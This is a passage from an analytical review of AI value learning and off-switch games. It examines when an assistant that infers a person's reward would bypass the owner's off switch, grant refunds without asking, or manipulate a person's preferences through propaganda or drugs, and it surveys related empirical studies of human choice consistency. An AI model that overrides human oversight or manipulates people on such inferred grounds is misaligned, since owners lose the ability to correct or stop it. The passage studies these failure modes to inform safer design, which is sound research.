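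Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last part is a conjecture. They can't measure the complexity of the sensible pair because nobody can write it down. The three-step argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible pair was a single character. But changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves silly pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but it allows mixtures, such as one in which the person ignores the reward in half of all situations and follows it greedily in the rest.

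Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both the sensible planner and the reward produces a pair that describes someone who wants the opposite of what the real person wants, and who fails to get it exactly as reliably as the real person succeeds. This pair predicts the same behaviour, and the two minus signs make the program barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

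*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the paper, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability. In physics this makes no practical difference, because either theory can be used for prediction. It matters for an assistant because the assistant acts on the reward function, and the two reward functions lead to opposite actions.

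### The assumption that people choose fairly well

The Boltzmann model avoids this problem by assumption. Its predictions depend only on the ratio of the reward to the noise level β, so someone with rewards −R and a noise level of −β would behave exactly like someone with R and β. Assistance games rule out the negative case by requiring β to be positive. An assistant therefore can't confirm by observation that people are approximately rational. It has to assume something like this before it can learn anything about their preferences from what they do.

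Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. They observe that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that people often agree with each other in these judgements. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would allow an assistant to infer the rest from data.

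This reply seems right, and it makes the theorem less alarming, since designers were never going to rely on behaviour and simplicity alone. Shah and colleagues, for example, tried to learn how people plan, and their method failed when it had neither such an assumption nor any known rewards. But the theorem also means designers can't check the assumption against behaviour alone.

Paul Christiano (2015) reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open.

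People usually judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an assistant to imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the assistant needs to know which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes. Christiano thinks that writing down a model of these mistakes is unlikely to be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is about right. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. Most of the encouraging experiments in the previous two sections involved narrow tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or crossing a grid.

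Some of the assumptions are easy to overlook because they don't concern biases. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. This person may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. In another example, a pilot is attacked in the cockpit and hits back. A system that learns values from video has to assume either that this was a choice or that it was a reflex, because the video doesn't show the pilot's mental processes.

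### A circular choice with three explanations

The incoherent owner from the first section prefers having the refrigerator cleared out tonight to tomorrow, tomorrow to never, and never to tonight. Suppose the owner makes the first two choices when asked in the morning. In the evening the assistant says it is about to start, and the owner presses the switch, which amounts to choosing never over tonight. A week later the refrigerator needs clearing out again. Whether the assistant should wait for permission this time depends on how it explains the three earlier choices.

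The assistant might attribute the inconsistency to noise. Suppose it knows that the three outcomes are worth 2, 1.5 and 0, but not which is which, and that the owner's noise level is β = 1. Under the Boltzmann formula, any cycle of three choices is as likely as the reverse cycle. The owner's answers therefore leave all six orders equally likely, so the assistant cannot tell whether the job is better or worse than nothing. The incentive to defer, Δ, is 0.43, so the assistant waits. But if the owner repeats both morning answers, Δ falls to exactly zero. If the owner repeats them once more, the assistant will bypass the switch.

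The second explanation is that the owner's preferences depend on context. The job is worth 2 on most evenings, but that evening the owner had a headache, which made the noise worse and the job worth −0.5. If the assistant thinks that the owner is equally likely to have a headache tonight, starting at once is worth 0.75 on average and waiting is worth 1, so Δ is 0.25. This owner always chooses correctly for the context, so Δ can never be negative, however often the owner presses the switch.

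Finally, the owner may be short-sighted. The noise is worth −3 and a clean refrigerator is worth 5, or 4.5 if the job waits until tomorrow. The owner counts anything that isn't happening right now at half its value. In the morning, both the noise and the benefit are in the future, so the job seems worth 1 if done tonight and 0.75 if done tomorrow, and both seem better than never doing it. In the evening, the noise is immediate and the same job seems worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5, so the owner presses the switch even though the job is really worth 2. An assistant with this model expects the owner to press the switch every evening, so waiting is worth 0 and starting at once is worth 2. Δ is therefore −2, and the assistant bypasses the switch.

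Watching for longer may not show which explanation is right. A short-sighted owner will press every evening, but so will an owner who really hates noise in the evenings. A complaint about the dirty refrigerator the next morning also fits both explanations, because the second owner may care about different things in the morning.

An assistant that accepts the third explanation may do more than ignore the switch. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann let an agent take over a person's behaviour, for example through propaganda or drugs. If the person is not fully rational, the agent can always get more of what the person wants by turning them into a perfect maximizer of their own reward function. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should not blindly obey an irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as the darker side of that argument. They note that their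 model cannot represent a person's interest in self-determination.

Even a rational owner isn't entirely safe from this agent. Suppose the agent can either leave the owner alone, which is worth 10, or give the owner a new craving that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1% probability to satisfying the craving being what the owner really wants. If the owner gets nothing of value in the other 99% of cases, the agent prefers to create the craving whenever satisfying a real want of this kind would be worth more than 1,000.

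### Looking inside the person

Evidence about how a person reached their choices might identify the right explanation if the choices themselves can't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

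Alice may have called because she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. But we could tell them apart if we could see how she made the decision. If she based it on a calculation about the cards, and calls when her chance of winning is high, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she based it on a judgement about Bob, and calls when her chance of winning is low, we would conclude that she wants to seduce him.

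This requires knowing what the parts of Alice's reasoning mean. That is easy in the example because Armstrong and Mindermann write it as a short program with variables named after cards and players. A brain has no such labels, so we would have to work out which activity represents an estimate of the cards. In practice we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behavior would again depend on normative assumptions.

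The theorem still applies if the assistant asks the owner, because the policy covers everything a person does, including saying "I pressed it by accident". To learn from that answer, the assistant has to assume that people usually describe their own mistakes correctly. This assumption seems reasonable for a slip in reaching for a light switch, but less reasonable for short-sightedness, which people may not notice in themselves.

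### Whether the off switch needs only one sign

Another reply is that the off switch doesn't require a full reward function. The assistant only has to know whether its plan is better or worse than stopping, which depends only on the sign of a single number, U. A perfectly rational owner's decision reveals this sign, however little the assistant knows about the owner's other preferences.

However, the pair with two minus signs reverses the sign. If that pair is right, the owner stops good plans and allows bad ones, so a press is evidence that the assistant should carry on. The reply therefore doesn't escape the theorem, but it reduces what designers have to assume to one modest claim, that the sensible pair is more likely than its opposite. Suppose the assistant knows that the owner will press the switch, and is unsure only which of these two pairs is right. The plan is worth −u if the sensible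 pair is right and +u if its opposite is, so the assistant should stop if it gives the sensible pair a probability above 50%. Both pairs make the same predictions, so a designer who sets this probability at 99% can expect it to stay there.

When the owner also makes ordinary mistakes, the assistant needs to know much more about the reward function than one sign. In the original refrigerator example, the assistant should stop deferring once the owner errs more than 27% of the time, and it can calculate this limit only if it knows the sizes of the benefit and the harm.

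The owner with circular preferences raises a different problem. Pressing the switch implies that doing the job tonight is worse than never doing it, but the owner's two morning answers together imply that it is better. The assistant has to choose between the two signs. If it were built to follow the owner's most recent direct answer about the plan in question, the switch would always work. But that would be a rule about who decides, and an assistant that maximizes an inferred reward has no reason to keep to it when the evidence points the other way.

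### Whether there is a true preference to find

All of this assumes that the owner has a real preference and that the assistant has to find it. Economists disagree about whether inconsistent choices reflect any such preference. The traditional approach, revealed preference, assumes that people are rational and infers their preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but note that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

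In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way to judge what is good for people from their choices without assuming that those choices reflect a coherent preference. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose the circular owner, offered all three options at once, picks tonight. Then tonight is better than tomorrow, and tomorrow is better than never. But tonight and never remain unranked, because the owner picks tonight when offered all three options and never when offered only those two. The resulting ranking is no longer circular, but it can't be used to determine whether the press was a mistake.

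Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to set aside choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. This would exclude the owner's choices of holiday mode. It might not exclude the evening press, because a short-sighted owner may still understand the options.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the broader practice of correcting people's choices to recover what they really want. They argue that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and that behavioural economists have given no psychological account of such an agent. Someone who reasons without mistakes need not arrive at any particular preference, so removing the mistakes may not leave a coherent preference.

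The standard assistance game builds in one side of this dispute by assuming that θ exists and that the human knows it. This assumption seems harmless for holiday mode, since an owner who reads the manual properly will agree that the earlier choices were mistakes. But the circular owner's morning and evening judgements may simply differ. If Infante and colleagues are right, an assistant that follows the morning judgement isn't discovering the owner's true preference, and no further evidence would show that it had chosen correctly.

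### People who can't rank their options

People may also make inconsistent choices because they have to choose between options they can't rank. In the example from Benavoli and colleagues, someone can't tell two similar risotto recipes apart, and little is at stake because either will do. But a person with several conflicting aims may be unable to rank options that differ a great deal.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models such a person as having two utility functions. In its running example, a worker at an online shop has to decide whether to refund a customer, and cares about both money and the shop's returns policy. Suppose a refund scores +3 for following the policy and −2 for money, while no refund scores 0 on both. Neither option is better on both counts. In the model, a worker who has to choose anyway weighs the two scores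 against each other, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next.

The paper proves that such a person looks noisy even if they are fully rational. The apparent noise has a standard deviation of

(variation in the weight) × |difference between the two scores|

If the weights average one half and vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the refund scores 0.5 on average and the apparent noise is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the worker grants the refund about 84% of the time. If the refund had instead scored +3 and +2, the worker would have granted it every time.

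Unlike Boltzmann noise, this noise grows with the stakes. If both scores double, to +6 and −4, the average and the noise double too, so the worker still refuses 16% of the time. Higher stakes made deference safer under the Boltzmann formula, but they don't here, where the refusals aren't errors.

An assistant that is sure a refund is worth 0.5 will treat each refusal as a mistake. Waiting for the worker is then worth 0.42, so Δ is −0.08 and the assistant grants refunds without asking. The paper concludes that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make an assistant avoid supervision by someone who has made no mistakes. It adds that the comparisons used to train language models generally force such choices, and it calls the procedure flawed from the start.

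The proposed remedy lets people say that they can't rank two options, and has the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. This seems feasible in simple cases. In one demonstration, a program given the number of utility functions (two) recovered both from 100 choices among 60 options, apart from differences that would not affect the choices. The assistant can still use ordinary probabilities, because the person's incomplete preferences don't make its own beliefs incomplete.

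With this change, the paper proves that no alternative dominates deferring to a rational person, meaning that none is better on every count. This holds whether or not the assistant is uncertain. If the person also makes random errors, deferring is always dominated when the assistant is certain, and may or may not be when it is uncertain. These results closely resemble those for a single utility function.

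But the guarantee doesn't cover every case. Suppose the assistant proposes the refund and the worker keeps the status quo because the refund isn't better on both counts. Deferring then scores 0 and 0, while granting the refund without asking scores +3 and −2. Neither option dominates the other, so the theorem doesn't forbid bypassing the worker. According to the paper, an assistant in this position remains undecided and takes no action. The design's safety depends on that default, because an assistant that picked an undominated option at random would sometimes bypass the worker.

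The circular owner may be in the same position as the worker. Suppose the owner cares about quiet and a clean refrigerator. Doing the job tonight scores −3 for quiet and 5 for cleanliness, doing it tomorrow scores −3 and 4.5, and never doing it scores 0 and 0. Tonight is at least as good as tomorrow on both counts, but neither can be ranked against never doing it. If the owner puts a weight of 0.41 on cleanliness in the morning and 0.37 in the evening, with the rest on quiet, the owner's choices form the circle described above. An owner who could say "I can't rank those" would state only the preference for tonight over tomorrow, so there would be no circle to explain.

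An assistant could test for this by improving one option slightly. A small bonus should settle the choice for someone who is close to indifferent, but it won't for someone who can't rank the options. If the refund scored 3.5 and −1.5 instead of 3 and −2, it still wouldn't be better on both counts. The test works only if the person can decline to choose, because a forced choice will always look like a preference.

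### Values with no common measure

*The Specification Trap* argues that learning several utility functions only postpones the difficulty. It relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. On this view, people can't rank some options because there is no correct weighting to find, so neither better information nor clearer thinking would help them.

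An assistant can store several utility functions without weighing them, but when it acts it has to choose one option. It could apply weights, which assumes the common measure that Berlin denied. It could choose arbitrarily, but then it would be hard to say that it was following human values. Or it could ask a person every time, which the paper says doesn't scale. The paper adds that the person's answer would show only what someone chose, not what the assistant ought to do.

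The paper also answers the reply that designers can simply assume a utility function and estimate it from data. It objects that this assumption is a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice, and that Berlin's argument shows it to be false. The first point is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's view that designers should make such commitments openly. The second is too strong, because Berlin's view is influential but contested, as the paper partly concedes elsewhere by writing "if Berlin is correct". A single utility function may also be close enough for tasks that involve little conflict between values, probably including clearing out a refrigerator.

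Designers of an off switch want the assistant to ask a person. People have limited attention, so the assistant can save its questions for decisions in which important values conflict. It is harder to explain why the assistant should ask. In the off-switch game, it defers because the owner's decision is evidence about whether the plan is good. If the plan is neither better nor worse than stopping, the decision can't provide that evidence. The assistant would then need a different reason to respect the decision, such as a rule that the choice belongs to the owner, and the standard assistance game doesn't contain one.

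## How consistent people's choices are

The owner with circular preferences is hypothetical, so it matters how often real people's choices contradict each other. Economists can test this without assuming anything about what people like.

### Testing choices for contradictions

Suppose the owner spends 20 a week on flour and milk. In week 1, flour costs 1 a bag and milk costs 2 a bottle, and the owner buys basket A, with 4 bags and 8 bottles. In week 2 the prices swap, and the owner buys basket B, with 7 bags and 6 bottles.

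| | Cost of basket A | Cost of basket B |
|---|---|---|
| **Week 1 prices** | 20 (bought) | 19 |
| **Week 2 prices** | 16 | 20 (bought) |

In week 1 the owner could have bought B with 1 left over, so buying A reveals a preference for A. In week 2 the owner could have bought A with 4 left over but bought B. No utility function that rises with both goods can explain both purchases.

With more purchases, choices can contradict each other in a longer loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such loops. By Afriat's theorem (1967), a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when a single utility function, continuous and increasing in every good, could have produced them all.

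GARP is pass or fail, so Afriat also proposed a score for near misses, the critical cost efficiency index. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, calls it arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality. To calculate it, we ignore savings up to the smallest percentage that removes every contradiction, then subtract that percentage from 1. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. In week 1, B was only 5% cheaper than A, so if we ignore savings of up to 5%, buying A no longer counts as preferring it to B. The week 2 purchase still counts as preferring B, but nothing now contradicts it. No smaller allowance would remove the contradiction, so the owner scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 as the threshold for treating someone as a utility maximizer, but no threshold follows from the theory.

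### Scores in experiments and shops

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. Only one account paid out, and each was equally likely to be chosen.

The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. Simulated people who chose at random averaged 0.659. Choi and colleagues found no contradictions in 23% of participants, and 45% scored above 0.95, but a tenth scored below 0.676, close to the random average. People under 35 averaged 0.92 and those 65 or over averaged 0.84, though scores varied much more within age groups than between them.

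More recent results are somewhat higher. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China averaged 0.941 on a similar task. Their actual purchases of meat and vegetables over two years averaged 0.946. The earlier experiments on risky choices cited in the paper had averages between 0.88 and 0.98.

The supermarket figure is weaker evidence of consistent choice than it looks. Chen and colleagues compared each customer's score with scores calculated after randomly shuffling that customer's spending shares between months. Only 23% of customers scored reliably higher on their real data than on the shuffled data, compared with 77% in the experimental task. A household that always spends about the same share on meat will score well even after shuffling, whether or not it considers prices.

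Consistency also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that an assistant could measure once. Choi and colleagues thought it might be a general ability, because people whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other factors. But Chen and colleagues found no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and their scores in the supermarket.

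Even within one task, the scores don't distinguish people well. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) analysed eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. In one of their own studies, 148 people did three versions of a sharing task twice. The reliability of the efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this mainly to small differences between people, and less to measurement error. An assistant that needs to know how noisy its owner's choices are would therefore learn little from such a test, and would do better to estimate the noise from the kind of decision it wants to defer on.

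### What a perfect score leaves open

A score of 1 means only that some utility function fits the choices. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score 1, although blue was often the more expensive account and no more likely to pay out. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people did almost exactly this.

Choi and colleagues tried to catch such mistakes by adding a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should treat the two accounts alike, so the mirror image shouldn't create new contradictions. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Part of the drop may be due to doubling the number of choices, which gives a careless person more chances to contradict themselves.

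A person with a systematic bias can also pass the test. In choices between money today and money tomorrow, the short-sighted owner would score 1, because today's amount plus half of tomorrow's is a valid utility function. If the owner's preferences differ between morning and evening, the contradiction appears only when the test includes choices from both times, so an experiment done in one sitting would miss it.

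The budget task also gives people all the information they need, namely an exchange rate and the odds of a coin toss. An owner judging an assistant's plan has to work out what the plan will do, often knowing less about it than the assistant does. Consistency in the budget task didn't even predict consistency in buying vegetables, so it is very weak evidence that someone would notice a flaw in a plan.

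### When people see their own contradictions

We can't tell from a score below 1 whether the person made a mistake or meant every choice. One way to find out is to show people their contradictory choices and let them decide what to change.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether 110 people, mostly students, followed the decision rules they accepted. Participants first decided whether to accept various rules that could make choices on their behalf. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules from decision theory, and only about 10% accepted rules that prescribed the opposite. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who had turned it down broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

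Finally, participants saw each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
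| Consistency: if you pick A over B once, always do | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with better chances of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that A and B share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

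Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule. By that standard, a little under half of the violations were mistakes. This share depends heavily on the mix of rules, since dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. For transitivity, the rule the circular owner breaks, people usually corrected their choices and hardly ever gave up the rule. Some of these corrections may reflect a willingness to go along with any rule, because people who had accepted one of the opposite rules also changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time.

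Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found that people were reliably more likely to correct violations of the standard rule than violations of its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. This doesn't establish that violations of the other rules were deliberate. For the consistency rule, for example, the comparison included only seven violations of the opposite rule.

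Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Participants corrected an average of 21% of their violations of this rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference is in the same direction as in the original experiment, but the comparable figure for the standard rule there was 71%. Half of the online participants also accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have been paying much attention.

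Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a very different result with 237 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules because they suspected that these had made the standard rules look better by comparison. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the standard rules. In one pair, the lottery with the better overall chances carried a 20% risk of winning nothing when the other would have paid €30, so someone who hates regret might knowingly choose the other.

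About a quarter of the cases were violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, 70% as intentional and 30% as mistakes. Intentional violations were more common than mistakes even for transitivity. They counted a violation as intentional if the person ended up both breaking the rule and declining to adopt it. That includes people who never accepted the rule, whom Nielsen and Rehbeck did not ask to reconsider, but also people who may just not have bothered to change anything.

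People's contradictory choices therefore seem to include both mistakes and deliberate choices, in proportions that depend on the rule and the options. For instance, an owner's choices may be circular because the owner dislikes regret. A reward function that covers only outcomes will make those choices look like errors, while one that includes regret could explain them. Showing the owner the conflicting choices would help distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices, though in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment more than a third of conflicts stayed unresolved.

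### People who rate AI outputs

Language models learn preferences partly from human raters, and how much these raters agree depends on what they are judging. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed 89% of the time on whether AI responses broke a specific written rule. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the scores that nine people gave to 300 responses.

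In *Play Favorites* (2025), all three trained raters gave an output the same score 81% of the time. High agreement can be misleading when most outputs deserve the same score. Three people who read none of the outputs and gave the most common score 93% of the time would also all agree about 80% of the time.

People agree less when the question is more open. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing the same AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called it a tie.

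Raters can disagree without any of them being careless. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar pairs of AI responses were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.61 on similarity of form but only 0.33 on similarity of meaning. Yet each rater gave stable answers when the same pair reappeared in reverse order. The raters apparently had different standards and applied them consistently. A model that assumes one shared standard would wrongly treat the differences between them as noise.

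Preferences between responses seem to be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people judge 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, but in only 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

We can convert these figures into rough error rates. If a rater picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, and the two judgements are independent, the judgements match with probability

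q² + (1 − q)²

A match rate of 68% implies a q of 80%, and 59% implies about 71%. In the refrigerator example, where the limit for deferring is a 27% error rate, the incentive to defer would be 0.16 for an owner who erred 20% of the time and −0.04 for one who erred 29% of the time. The sample is small, and choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task from deciding whether to stop a plan. The conversion from match rate to q also assumes that a rater's usual favourite is the better response. A rater with a strong bias could pick the worse response both times, and the match would count as evidence of reliability.

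## Trials of assistants that assume noisily rational users

An assistant can be useful without a perfect account of how people choose. Someone building a house may work in an odd order and misplace a few bricks, and a helper who treats all of this as random error may still build the right walls. Several research groups have tested assumptions like this with real people, mostly measuring speed, satisfaction or the accuracy of predictions. Few of their results concern what happens when a person tries to correct the assistant.

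### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, but both can move around and place or break blocks. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

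An action that brings the building closer to the blueprint earns both players 1 point, and one that takes it further away loses them 1 point. Breaking a wrong block earns the point back, so the assistant's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

A standard learning method failed at this game because the assistant's blocks were usually wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the person from acting. In the method that worked, a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

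The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two pursue the blueprint almost perfectly, one of them with random errors that approximate the Boltzmann formula. Three imitate the recorded behaviour of five people over 18 building sessions. The last three combine imitation with planning, by searching for moves that advance the house without straying far from what the imitator would do. These are the results for the main types, next to those of real people building alone:

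| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.2 | 79% | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.9 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what a person did, averaged over actions. If these are natural logarithms, an error of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%, and an error of 12.2 to about 1 in 200,000. The noisily rational model therefore did worse than a uniform guess among the game's 20,000 or so actions.

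This doesn't rule out every noisily rational model. The one in the table built about three times as much as people did in the first three minutes, so its noise level was probably far too low. More noise would have slowed it down, but wouldn't necessarily have given it people's habits.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated builder and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing builders did worst, and those trained with builders that used imitation and planning did best. The researchers used one of these best performers in their trial with people, so the assistant in the best-known trial of an assistance game doesn't assume that users are noisily rational.

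Sixteen participants each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the new assistant, with a second assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The order of the last four varied, and participants didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the second assistant and 4.0 for the human player. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than when building alone. In simulation, the same assistant had cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

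The trial is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a complicated task, but weaker evidence about the human model. The competing assistant learned to imitate a human helper from only nine sessions. No participant worked with an assistant trained with a noisily rational model of the builder, so we don't know how much less helpful the assistant would have been to real people if the researchers had used that simpler model.

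Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break the other wrong ones too. The theory predicts this behaviour, but the evidence for it consists of examples and comments. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often the assistant responded this way, or how often it put back a block the person had just removed.

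The game also has no off switch. Participants could see their goal on the screen, so they might have misplaced a block, but they couldn't have been short-sighted about what they wanted or unable to rank two houses.

### Where the Boltzmann formula mispredicts people

Earlier experiments help explain why a noisily rational model might predict people badly. One reason is that the Boltzmann formula always gives the better of two options a probability of at least one half, so if most people choose the worse one, the formula can at best predict an even split.

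Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, looked for such cases in risky choices. In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light, and a fine for returning a rental car late if they stopped. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, driving on had the smaller expected loss, but most people chose to stop.

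Kwon and colleagues modelled people with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people exaggerate small probabilities and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. When a traffic light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the right choice, and this model and noisy rationality predicted people's behaviour about equally well. Noisy rationality also looks adequate when one option is clearly better. In trials where the options' expected values were far apart, people chose the better one 93% of the time.

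In the next task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. Ten people then built towers with a real arm and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot modelled people as noisily rational, it reached for the cups for the unstable tower and got in people's way. With the risk-aware model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled less far.

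Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter distance the arm travelled as a gain in safety, because the arm travelled farther whenever it interfered with the person. Distance is a reasonable measure of safety for a machine moving near someone's hands, but it doesn't show whether the person could have stopped or corrected the arm.

Prospect theory's better predictions in the surveys are weaker evidence than they seem. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they used to score them, and prospect theory has enough extra parameters to match almost any split between two options. The trial with the robot arm is stronger evidence, though it had only ten participants.

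It is also debatable whether these people were making a mistake. They gave up one expected point to avoid an 80% chance of getting nothing, which is ordinary caution, and a reward function that included caution would make the choice rational. But Kwon and colleagues had encouraged them to earn as many points as they could. The distinction matters once an assistant can act on its own judgement, because it should help with the stable tower if it treats caution as a preference, but has a reason to build the unstable one anyway if it treats caution as a bias.

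The formula also mispredicts people when some options are nearly the same. Suppose two equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two near-copies of the right-hand route, the predicted probability of going left drops to 25%, although the person has no new reason to go right.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the Boltzmann formula's predictions with 80 people online. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. When other participants had three routes on the right, 41% chose the left, whereas the formula predicted 23%. The paper's alternative model, which gives each option less weight the more similar options there are, predicted 47.5%. This was closer, but the model missed a preference for one of the three right-hand routes.

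The same flaw would distort how an assistant interprets its off switch. Suppose the household assistant offers the owner three nearly identical ways to clear out the refrigerator, plus the option of stopping. At β = 1, the formula predicts that the owner will stop a good job only 4% of the time, compared with 12% when there is a single plan. If the owner presses the switch, the assistant's confidence that the job is good falls from 80% to 17%, rather than to 33% with a single plan. The near-copies also make the owner's permission weaker evidence that the job is good.

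Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. To interpret a demonstration, the robot has to compare it with a sample of other paths the person could have taken. In a task about keeping the mug away from a laptop, the new model's conclusions varied less from sample to sample than the Boltzmann model's when each sample had up to 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment can't show which model was more accurate.

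Another problem is that the formula treats errors as independent of one another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead apply the randomness to whole policies. Someone with a slightly bad policy will keep making the same mistakes, so an assistant can learn to expect them within a single session. Laidlaw and Dragan report that their model predicts people and supports collaboration as well as imitation does, while using far less data.

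The Minecraft results also suggest that people's habits persist. When people built alone, the imitating model's error was 1.89 with a memory of earlier actions and 2.13 without one. For their assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues started from recordings of people and added some planning, rather than returning to a corrected Boltzmann formula. This suits a game in which five people can supply enough data, but such data would be harder to collect for rare decisions such as stopping an assistant in an emergency.

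### What language models assume about people

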